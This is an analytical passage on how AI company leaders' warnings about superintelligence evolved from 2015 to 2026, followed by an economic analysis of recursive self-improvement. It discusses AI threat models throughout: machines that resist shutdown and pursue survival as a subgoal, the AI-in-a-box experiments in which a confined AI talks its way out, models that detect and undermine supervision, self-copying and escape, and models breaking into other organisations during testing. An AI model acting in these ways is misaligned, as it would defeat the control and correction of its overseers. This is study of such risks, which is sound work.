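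Musk's demon illustrates overconfidence vividly but misrepresents the argument, because a demon is malicious and Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that a machine without malice could be just as dangerous. Samuel's old objection that a machine is not a genie has some force against Musk's version of the warning, but not against theirs.

### Altman's posts of 2015

Sam Altman gave the reasons that Musk had left out. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups. He wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

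The post covers the first three steps of the argument. On ability, Altman suggested that human creativity might come from a few algorithms running on a lot of computing power, in which case researchers could be one algorithm away from matching it. On speed, he wrote that progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical", because self-improving software would improve exponentially. On goals, he said a machine that wasn't evil might still wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do without wishing the bacteria any harm.

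Altman also said that survival would be a useful subgoal for many programs, whatever their designers had told them to maximise, an idea known as instrumental convergence. He said he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

In his second post, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, he wanted every government to regulate the development of superhuman machines, and thought the United States would need a new agency for it. Past a certain level of capability, developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He wasn't optimistic that this would stop anything except accidental errors, because "humans will always be the weak link". He cited the AI-in-a-box experiments, in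 which Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a text chat and persuaded some of the people guarding it to let him out. Vinge had predicted the same weakness in 1993.

On competition, Altman said regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". This is the least careful part of the two posts, because it matters much less who builds a machine if nobody can control it, and because anyone who considers himself one of the good guys now has a reason to hurry.

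Altman could also be flippant about the risk. In a conference interview in the summer of 2015, he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). He also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

### The founding of OpenAI

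Musk and Altman became co-chairs of OpenAI in December 2015. Its stated purpose was to advance AI in the way that would most benefit humanity as a whole, and to spread the benefits widely. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that AI should empower individuals and be freely available, "not a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Elektor's *OpenAI* presents this remark alongside Bostrom's question of how to control a superintelligence at all.

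In his posts, Altman had warned about a machine that nobody controls, but in the interview the two men warned about one controlled by a single person or company. Giving everyone access helps against a monopoly, but it doesn't make any of the machines safer.

In *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex within days of OpenAI's launch in 2015, Scott Alexander objected to the plan to make AI widely available. He imagined an invention that lets anyone build an atomic weapon at home, but usually blows up half the world if the builder makes a mistake. The authorities, pleased that no country can monopolise it, send instructions to every household, and the whole world is destroyed within a week. Musk had told Steven Levy that "we want AI to be widespread", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's repost of the essay. OpenAI's founders expected many well-behaved AIs to restrain the occasional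 bad one. That works only if most AIs do what their owners want, so it assumes a solution to the problem that had worried Altman earlier that year.

### The warnings of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Senator Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, though the 2015 posts don't discuss jobs. Altman replied that "there will be an impact on jobs" and that he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future, according to CNN (2023).

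Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong" (CBS News, *Father of ChatGPT*), but he did not say how. He came closest to the older argument when he proposed licensing the most capable models and gave a model's ability to copy itself and escape as an example of what to test for. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman said OpenAI was founded on the belief that safe AI offers "tremendous possibilities for humanity", which was half of the reason he had given in 2015.

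He was more direct outside the Senate. Six days after the hearing, he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in the post on governing superintelligence that "the possibility of existential risk" meant the world could not only react to events. They suggested an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They also suggested the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capability grows each year.

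The three men also explained why OpenAI was building the technology anyway. They expected enormous benefits, and they thought that stopping everyone would take something like global surveillance and that even that might fail. They were using the claim about competition, step six, as a reason to continue. This argument is weaker than it looks, because they also proposed tracking computing power and energy use so that inspectors could enforce safety rules, and the same tracking would make a halt easier to enforce.

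On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for people to sign. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included senior people from most of the leading AI companies, whose affiliations are listed below.

| Company | Signatories include |
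|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Lila Ibrahim, David Silver, Ian Goodfellow |
| Google | James Manyika, Marian Rogers Croak |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott, Eric Horvitz |
| xAI | Igor Babuschkin, Tony Wu |
| Inflection AI | Mustafa Suleyman |
| Stability AI | Emad Mostaque |

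Meta is the obvious exception, as none of its leaders had signed the extinction statement at the time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The sentence gives no reason, probability or remedy. Someone could sign it out of fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, or that a machine will resist being switched off. The Center kept it short to make such worries easier to voice. Unlike the open letter two months earlier, which called for a pause, it didn't commit anyone to stop anything. It is good evidence that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were willing to publicly acknowledge a risk of extinction, but it doesn't show which argument had convinced them.

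The best company statement of the argument in 2023 is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. They wrote on 5 July that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They admitted that nobody had a way to control such a system or stop it from going rogue.

Their reason is a version of step four. Developers were training models partly by having people rate their answers, and people can't reliably rate the work of a system much smarter than they are. In a footnote, Sutskever and Leike added that a future model might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

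OpenAI planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align its successors. To check this AI, OpenAI would use other AI systems to help judge its work, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether the tests caught them. The company promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far and set a target of four years. Training misaligned models on purpose is sensible, because a test that misses a known fault is no use. But the plan needs the first automated researcher to be trustworthy, and people would have to establish that without its help.

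### The Gentle Singularity beside the 2015 post

Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* on his blog on 10 June 2025. It covers the same subject as his 2015 posts, so readers can compare his claims, reasons, certainty and proposed remedies then and in 2025.

In 2015, Altman wrote about whether humanity would survive superintelligence. In 2025, he wrote that humanity "is close to building digital superintelligence" and that the future "can be vastly better than the present", and did not mention extinction. He did say that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" could do a great deal of harm, and that some things would go really wrong, but he meant mistakes that society would learn from.

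Altman's 2025 example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling and does it by working against what they want in the long run. The example repeats part of the older reasoning, Wiener's point about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, and it fits the remark about Stanford programs. Altman left out the next step, that a capable system with the wrong purpose also gathers resources and protects itself, so misalignment looks like a product fault.

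He discussed AI self-improvement in both pieces but drew opposite lessons from it. In 2015 he warned that it meant "things could get out of control very quickly", although he allowed that the change might be gradual. In 2025 he welcomed the use of AI in AI research, calling it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He reassured readers that progress looks vertical when they look ahead and flat when they look back, but is "one smooth curve".

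That is true of an exponential curve, where each doubling takes as long as the one before, so people who coped with the last doubling have some reason to expect to cope with the next. In 2015, however, Altman had described progress as a double exponential, where each doubling takes less time than the last. Even if that curve is smooth, people have less and less time to adjust and may eventually have too little to react. His 2025 essay gives a reason to expect the steeper curve. If AI lets researchers do ten years' work in one year, or in a month, he writes, the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different".

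In 2015 Sam Altman couldn't say whether superhuman machines were ten years away or a hundred, but he was fairly sure they would be dangerous, and wrote that surviving them "may not be possible". By 2025 he was sure about the timing and wrote that "the takeoff has started". He had become vague about the danger, writing only that "we do need to solve the safety issues". This is odd, because if his 2015 argument was right, the danger becomes more pressing as superintelligence approaches.

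In 2025 Altman wrote that the industry was "building a brain for the world", whereas in 2015 he had wanted the first superhuman machine to have no effect on the world except to detect others like it. He also no longer proposed a regulator. He now proposed solving alignment first, by which he meant a robust guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. This order keeps the most important condition from the older warnings, but he no longer said who would check that developers had met it before they moved to the second stage.

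He had already argued for wide access when OpenAI began, and he could now also cite experience. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every day, and they had adapted to it faster than he would have guessed. This is fair evidence about how society copes with useful but fairly weak systems, and Clara Collier's point about learning from weaker models as they come along gives it some weight. It is much weaker evidence about how society would cope with systems that can outplan the people in charge of them.

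Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, records that people on social media argued fiercely over whether AI had begun to improve itself. Zvi Mowshowitz was more concerned with Altman's tone. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he thanked Altman for publishing his views but objected that Altman was telling people everything would be fine when by default it would not be. Altman had made a similar point in 2015, when he wrote that the good outcome was, in his opinion, "not the default case".

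### Zuckerberg, Suleyman and OpenAI in late 2025

Mark Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence" on 30 July 2025. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly so far, and that superintelligence was now in sight. He wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence to help them pursue their own aims, and said rivals wanted instead to run superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. He acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and said Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly.

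Zuckerberg kept the claim about self-improvement but left out the one about goals. The danger in his letter comes from what other companies might do with the technology, much as it did in the OpenAI founders' interview with Levy. Alexander's reply to them also applies to Zuckerberg, because a personal superintelligence empowers its owner only if it does what the owner wants.

Mustafa Suleyman kept much more of the earlier warnings about superintelligence. He co-founded DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement as head of Inflection AI, and was running Microsoft's AI division when he published an essay on "humanist superintelligence" on 6 November 2025. He asked how people could contain, let alone align, something designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He proposed not building such a system. Microsoft would instead aim for systems with limited autonomy that solve particular problems, such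 as those in medicine, and stay under human control.

Suleyman takes the control problem seriously, but his approach relies partly on changing the meaning of "superintelligence". A system that beats every doctor at diagnosis and does little else is not a superintelligence in the usual sense. He also has to answer Bostrom's point that such limits are temporary.

OpenAI published its own post, *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), on the same day. It describes two schools of thought. One sees AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In this view, AI will spread as the printing press and the internet did, and society will have time to adapt using ordinary laws. In the other view, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed nobody has seen before, and ordinary regulation can't do much about it.

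OpenAI placed the AI of 2025 roughly in the normal category, and asked for minimal new rules on it and no separate law in each of the 50 states. For superintelligence, it wanted to work closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries. Its 2023 post on governance had the same two levels, with light rules below a threshold and strict ones above it. By 2025, however, OpenAI had dropped the international inspectorate and the suggested limit on annual growth. It instead made the milder suggestion that safety research could help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as self-improving systems came closer.

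It is hard to know when to switch from the ordinary rules to the strict ones. If tests may miss what a model can do or intends to do, as argued in step four, developers might still be applying the ordinary rules after building a model that needs the strict ones.

OpenAI's post called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic", which is milder than the "human extinction" it had warned of in July 2023. Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) was therefore wrong to describe the post as one of the company's starkest warnings yet. In its firmest sentence, OpenAI wrote that nobody should "deploy" superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. Two weeks earlier, signatories of a public statement had called for a ban on developing superintelligence at all. The difference between developing and deploying turned out to be important, because the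 models that broke into other organisations in 2026 did so during testing.

Altman's worries had also changed. In October 2025 he said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) that AI persuading people by accident concerned him more than AI taking over on purpose. That concern is closer to step five, which doesn't require a machine to rebel, than to the indifferent machine he described in 2015. That December, for OpenAI's tenth anniversary, he wrote in the company's *Ten years* that he was "almost certain" it would build superintelligence within another ten years, and that he had never been more optimistic about its research.

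### Who had read whom

For some of these statements, there is evidence that the leader got the idea from the earlier writers. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, reported that Musk made his comments after reading Bostrom's book. Musk then gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for grants to researchers working on such risks. The sum was large for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each.

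In his first serious warning about the danger, in 2015, future OpenAI head Sam Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser and Dario Amodei ("especially Dario"), then a researcher at Baidu and later the head of Anthropic. Because Amodei helped with that warning, his and Altman's statements should not count as independent evidence when they agree about the danger today.

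Yudkowsky is linked to the founding of both OpenAI and DeepMind. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg met Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky had persuaded some of these people that superintelligence was possible and important, but had not persuaded them to refrain from pursuing it.

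Leaders who talked with the people giving the warnings didn't always change their minds. In early 2023, Altman sent Nate Soares of MIRI a draft of an OpenAI post about planning for AGI. Soares doubted that releasing weaker systems one at a time would prepare anyone for a stage when developers get only one try. Altman kept that part of the plan but deleted a sentence about another idea, which Soares had said would work only if the early systems were already very well aligned.

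Other statements only resemble the earlier warnings. Musk's "boot loader" tweet recalls Butler, but nothing in it suggests that he had Butler in mind. Sutskever and Leike's point about supervision is close to Wiener's warning that people may not understand a machine in time to stop it, but they cite neither Wiener nor Bostrom. They may have reached the point independently, since anyone who trains models on human ratings will eventually get an answer that the raters can't judge.

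## AI that improves AI

Step two of the argument, that AI may advance fast by improving itself, goes back to one paragraph by I. J. Good. The paragraph is short enough to examine premise by premise, and economists have since built a quantitative model of its central claim.

### Good's argument

Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

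The premises are hard to dispute, mainly because of how the machine is defined. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity also beats them at engineering. Because the argument relies on this definition, it can't show that anyone will build such a machine. It also doesn't cover a machine that is superb at writing code but poor at choosing research directions, which is roughly what developers have in late 2026.

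Good's argument also has a gap. Good shows that the machine could design better machines than people can, but an explosion requires it to design better machines than itself. These amount to the same thing only if people designed the first machine. Good probably assumed they would, since he thought the designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. Today's developers train models they don't fully understand, so they "design" them only in a looser sense. I think most readers would agree that the argument still holds, because setting up the training is also intellectual work, and a machine that did it better should get a better model.

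The argument's weakness is the word "unquestionably". Suppose each machine designs a better one, but each improvement is half the size of the last (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5). The machines keep improving forever, but they always remain less than 22 per cent better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in general terms. Even if AI does all the research, an explosion might not follow if good ideas become harder to find, or if the work has to wait for something that AI can't speed up.

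*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers, in which each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. Good's argument can apply to this loop as well as to a single program rewriting its own code. AI companies already have all the parts of the loop, but that doesn't show that it sustains itself, because AI can do a growing share of the research without each round making the next one easier.

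### The growth model

Good needed a premise about how quickly research gets harder compared with how quickly the researchers get better. Economists express this comparison as a single number, r, which is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software capability means how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done doubles capability twice.

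Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling software capability doubles the effective number of AI researchers. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. If r = 0.5, for example, each doubling needs four times as much research from twice as many researchers, so it takes twice as long as the one before.

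If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go like this:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. At exactly 1, capability still doubles every year, which is fast, but people can plan around a steady rate. At 0.5, the first three doublings take seven years, even though AI does all the work.

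At r = 2 the formula also gives infinitely many doublings within about 41 months, which is impossible. Hardware has physical limits, so r has to drop below 1 at some point. The model can't predict how much progress comes before that, and even a brief acceleration might take AI well past human ability.

### Estimates of r

The most prominent recent estimates of r appear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which 22 researchers published on 28 September 2026 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three areas of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90 per cent intervals of about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, so the data suggest acceleration but do not establish it.

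Chan and colleagues then estimate how fast progress might become. They write r as λ/β, where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before (2^(β − λ)). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as today.

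This formula matches the simpler one only when λ is 1. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate each other's work. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17, which would do little to reassure anyone alarmed by the shorter estimate.

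The data are a bigger problem than the formula. They come from years when developers were rapidly adding both researchers and computing power. Some ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, give large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and small gains otherwise. Estimates that credit such gains to research alone make r too high. But most of these estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make r too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to estimate research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area.

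Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed an earlier study of software research and found that returns might be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence wasn't conclusive. The paper said developers should prepare for that possibility anyway. It also cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of machines matching people at intellectual work.

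### What the model ignores

The model assumes that AI researchers would be plentiful, and there is a good case for this. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that took up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would need about as much computing power to run as today's models.

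Those millions would also need chips for their experiments. A fixed stock of chips would prevent a software explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, but not if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and say that only more data will settle the question.

Another limit is the time it takes to train a frontier model, which can be three months or more. Under the formula, with r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the fifth doubling takes three months and the sixth about two, so capability would soon have to double in less time than a training run takes. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much either would help.

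Data may also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. Models can generate their own training data where a computer can check the results, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results.

The parts of AI development that AI doesn't improve also limit overall progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this sort, in which progress accelerates until the process that AI hasn't improved uses most of the computing power. During a spurt, progress would look much like the start of an intelligence explosion.

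The model also leaves out money, which could speed up progress. Better AI systems bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips. This loop is slower because companies have to build factories and data centres, but it can continue after new software ideas become scarce.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026, has the most detailed public figures from inside an AI developer. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code, not their value.

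Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. One reader replied to Kwa that his own team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. When code takes less work to write, people test ideas they wouldn't have bothered with before, so code output can rise eightfold without much effect on research.

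Surveys have similar problems. The median respondent in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff thought that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Technical workers in a broader survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR (2026) found that a previous Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed it.

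Tests with a fixed goal give clearer results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns against reading these results as speedups in real training, because they depend on how inefficient the original code was.

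Judgment is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time. The test favours the models because Anthropic included only human choices it already knew to be poor. When the company repeated it with 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, but it falls far short of showing that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff.

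In September Anthropic published a more direct figure. Claude was "leading" 26 per cent of the company's research and development, meaning it carried out complex tasks from start to finish on a simple instruction, with people supervising. Chan and colleagues give the figure for March as 1 per cent. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, a version of Claude did the rating on an outside company's scale, and people then checked the results. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had worked without human involvement. The rise is too steep for generous rating to explain all of it, but the exact number is open to doubt because Anthropic's model rated its own contribution.

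OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had built its "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security noted that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

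### Whether progress has sped up

METR's November report on Anthropic is the best evidence that AI has sped up AI progress, which doesn't follow just from AI doing a lot of the research. METR compared the company's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, though it called that figure uncertain.

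METR gave reasons to doubt its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind several times during the investigation. Staff told METR that they were now up to 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

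METR's result seems to have surprised people who knew the subject. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these questions closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and defended the company's decision to redact the most important evidence. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

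Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's figures for real research work and concluded that the rate of progress had not risen. People disagree partly because they count different models. As thezvi concedes, anyone looking only at public models could argue that the rate was unchanged apart from a jump at Mythos. That is hard to argue for Anthropic once the models it has kept internal are included. But Naam relies mostly on messy tasks at OpenAI, and METR on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, so both could be right. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model, in which "narrow" capabilities such as optimising code accelerate while broader ones don't.

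Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop could sustain itself without more people or chips. They estimate that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch index by about 0.065 points, and that 1 per cent more research effort eventually yields about 1 per cent more efficiency. On these estimates, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research about 15 per cent more productive, because each 1 per cent gain in efficiency then leads to roughly another 1 per cent.

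They find that the actual return has been about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence from studies that AI helped engineers at all. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, that is 9 per cent for each of the 16 points. At this rate, a 1 per cent gain leads to a further gain of only about 0.6 per cent, so the effect dies away.

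Because the fourfold estimate is probably too high, the true average may be well under 9 per cent. But the average covers more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest models may be returning more. Cunningham and colleagues made the same point on 15 September, before METR published its report. METR's doubling doesn't show that the threshold has been passed either, because progress can speed up while AI takes over more of the work and then settle down again once little is left to take over.

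### Slow adoption as a brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in "AI as Normal Technology" that faster AI research doesn't by itself make the rest of the world change quickly. People first have to turn new methods into products, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around them. Factories gained relatively little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and jobs, which took decades. In medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and testing slow adoption further. For these reasons, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

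As evidence, Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Favaro and Clark concede much of the point. They write that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or hold an election before the constitution allows it, and that for most people these bottlenecks will set the pace.

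Slow adoption does much less to hold back the research itself, because a company can use a new model to help build the next one almost immediately, without waiting for customers, regulators or factories. Hospitals could take 20 years to adopt a system, and its developer could be struggling to supervise that system's successors long before then. Adoption matters more for the financial loop, since companies need revenue or investors to pay for chips. Local opposition can also slow that loop. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

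Slow institutions could also make matters worse. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the benefits will arrive slowly, but the same delays would affect some of the defences.

### What the leaders take from Good

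Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, came close to repeating Good's argument in an interview with *The Guardian* in December 2025. He described a system as intelligent as a person building a much smarter one, which then does the same, and said that nobody could predict where this would end. Storyboard18's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI could design its own successor by 2030* reports that he expected a decision between 2027 and 2030 on whether to allow this. Good thought the process would follow once the first machine existed, whereas Kaplan calls it a choice, and one of the gravest that society faces.

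Favaro and Clark think AI could plausibly come to build its own successors if present trends hold, but they say this isn't inevitable and describe two other possibilities. In one, progress levels off because research judgment doesn't improve with scale or because chips and electricity run short. In the other, which they think the evidence points to, AI does most of the work while people still choose the research directions and judge the results.

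Favaro and Clark also give a reason for worry that Good's paragraph lacks. Today's models occasionally misbehave, and if such models build their successors, the faults could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control. Good's proviso about docility concerns only the first machine, but Favaro and Clark point out that a fault too small to matter in one model might matter a great deal several models later. They admit that the opposite could also happen, with well-aligned models finding solutions that people have missed.

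Their argument that progress will compound even if AI lacks good judgment is less convincing. They say that most research is perspiration, which AI can do, so a few people choosing directions could steer far more work than before. That's true up to a point, but if 5 per cent of the work must stay with people and they get no faster at it, even infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole by a factor of 20 at most. Favaro and Clark themselves cite this limit, known as Amdahl's law, when they report that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A twentyfold speedup would still be enormous, but the intelligence explosion Good described has no such limit.

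OpenAI had warned about the same process in a December 2025 blog post, before Anthropic's post. It called recursive self-improvement potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). OpenAI is nonetheless trying to automate AI research, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry slows down. Chan and colleagues cite his September 2026 essay, *An alien mind*, as evidence that the leading companies have this aim.

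Pachocki also co-wrote the September paper with 21 others, including Jack Clark and the economist Anton Korinek, both of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They write that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, that this might set off an intelligence explosion, and that people could then lose control. They cite Good's paper first and Turing's talk on intelligent machinery second, so the company scientists among them had the earlier warnings in mind.

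The paper is more cautious than Good. It says "could" where he said "unquestionably", and it discusses at length what might prevent an explosion. It also treats the speed of an explosion as something governments can influence. It calls for companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, and suggests that governments consider limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period. It acknowledges that a government could abuse such powers by holding back every company except one it favours.

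### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei has proposed the most specific limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) lists a speed limit on self-improvement among five principles for legislation. He calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. He says current models can't do it but may be able to soon.

Under Amodei's proposal, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. People would use the time to study the new model before it influenced the next one.

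Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay, which applies to any newly trained model that advances the frontier but exempts safety work. Amodei says the company may lengthen the delay and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model.

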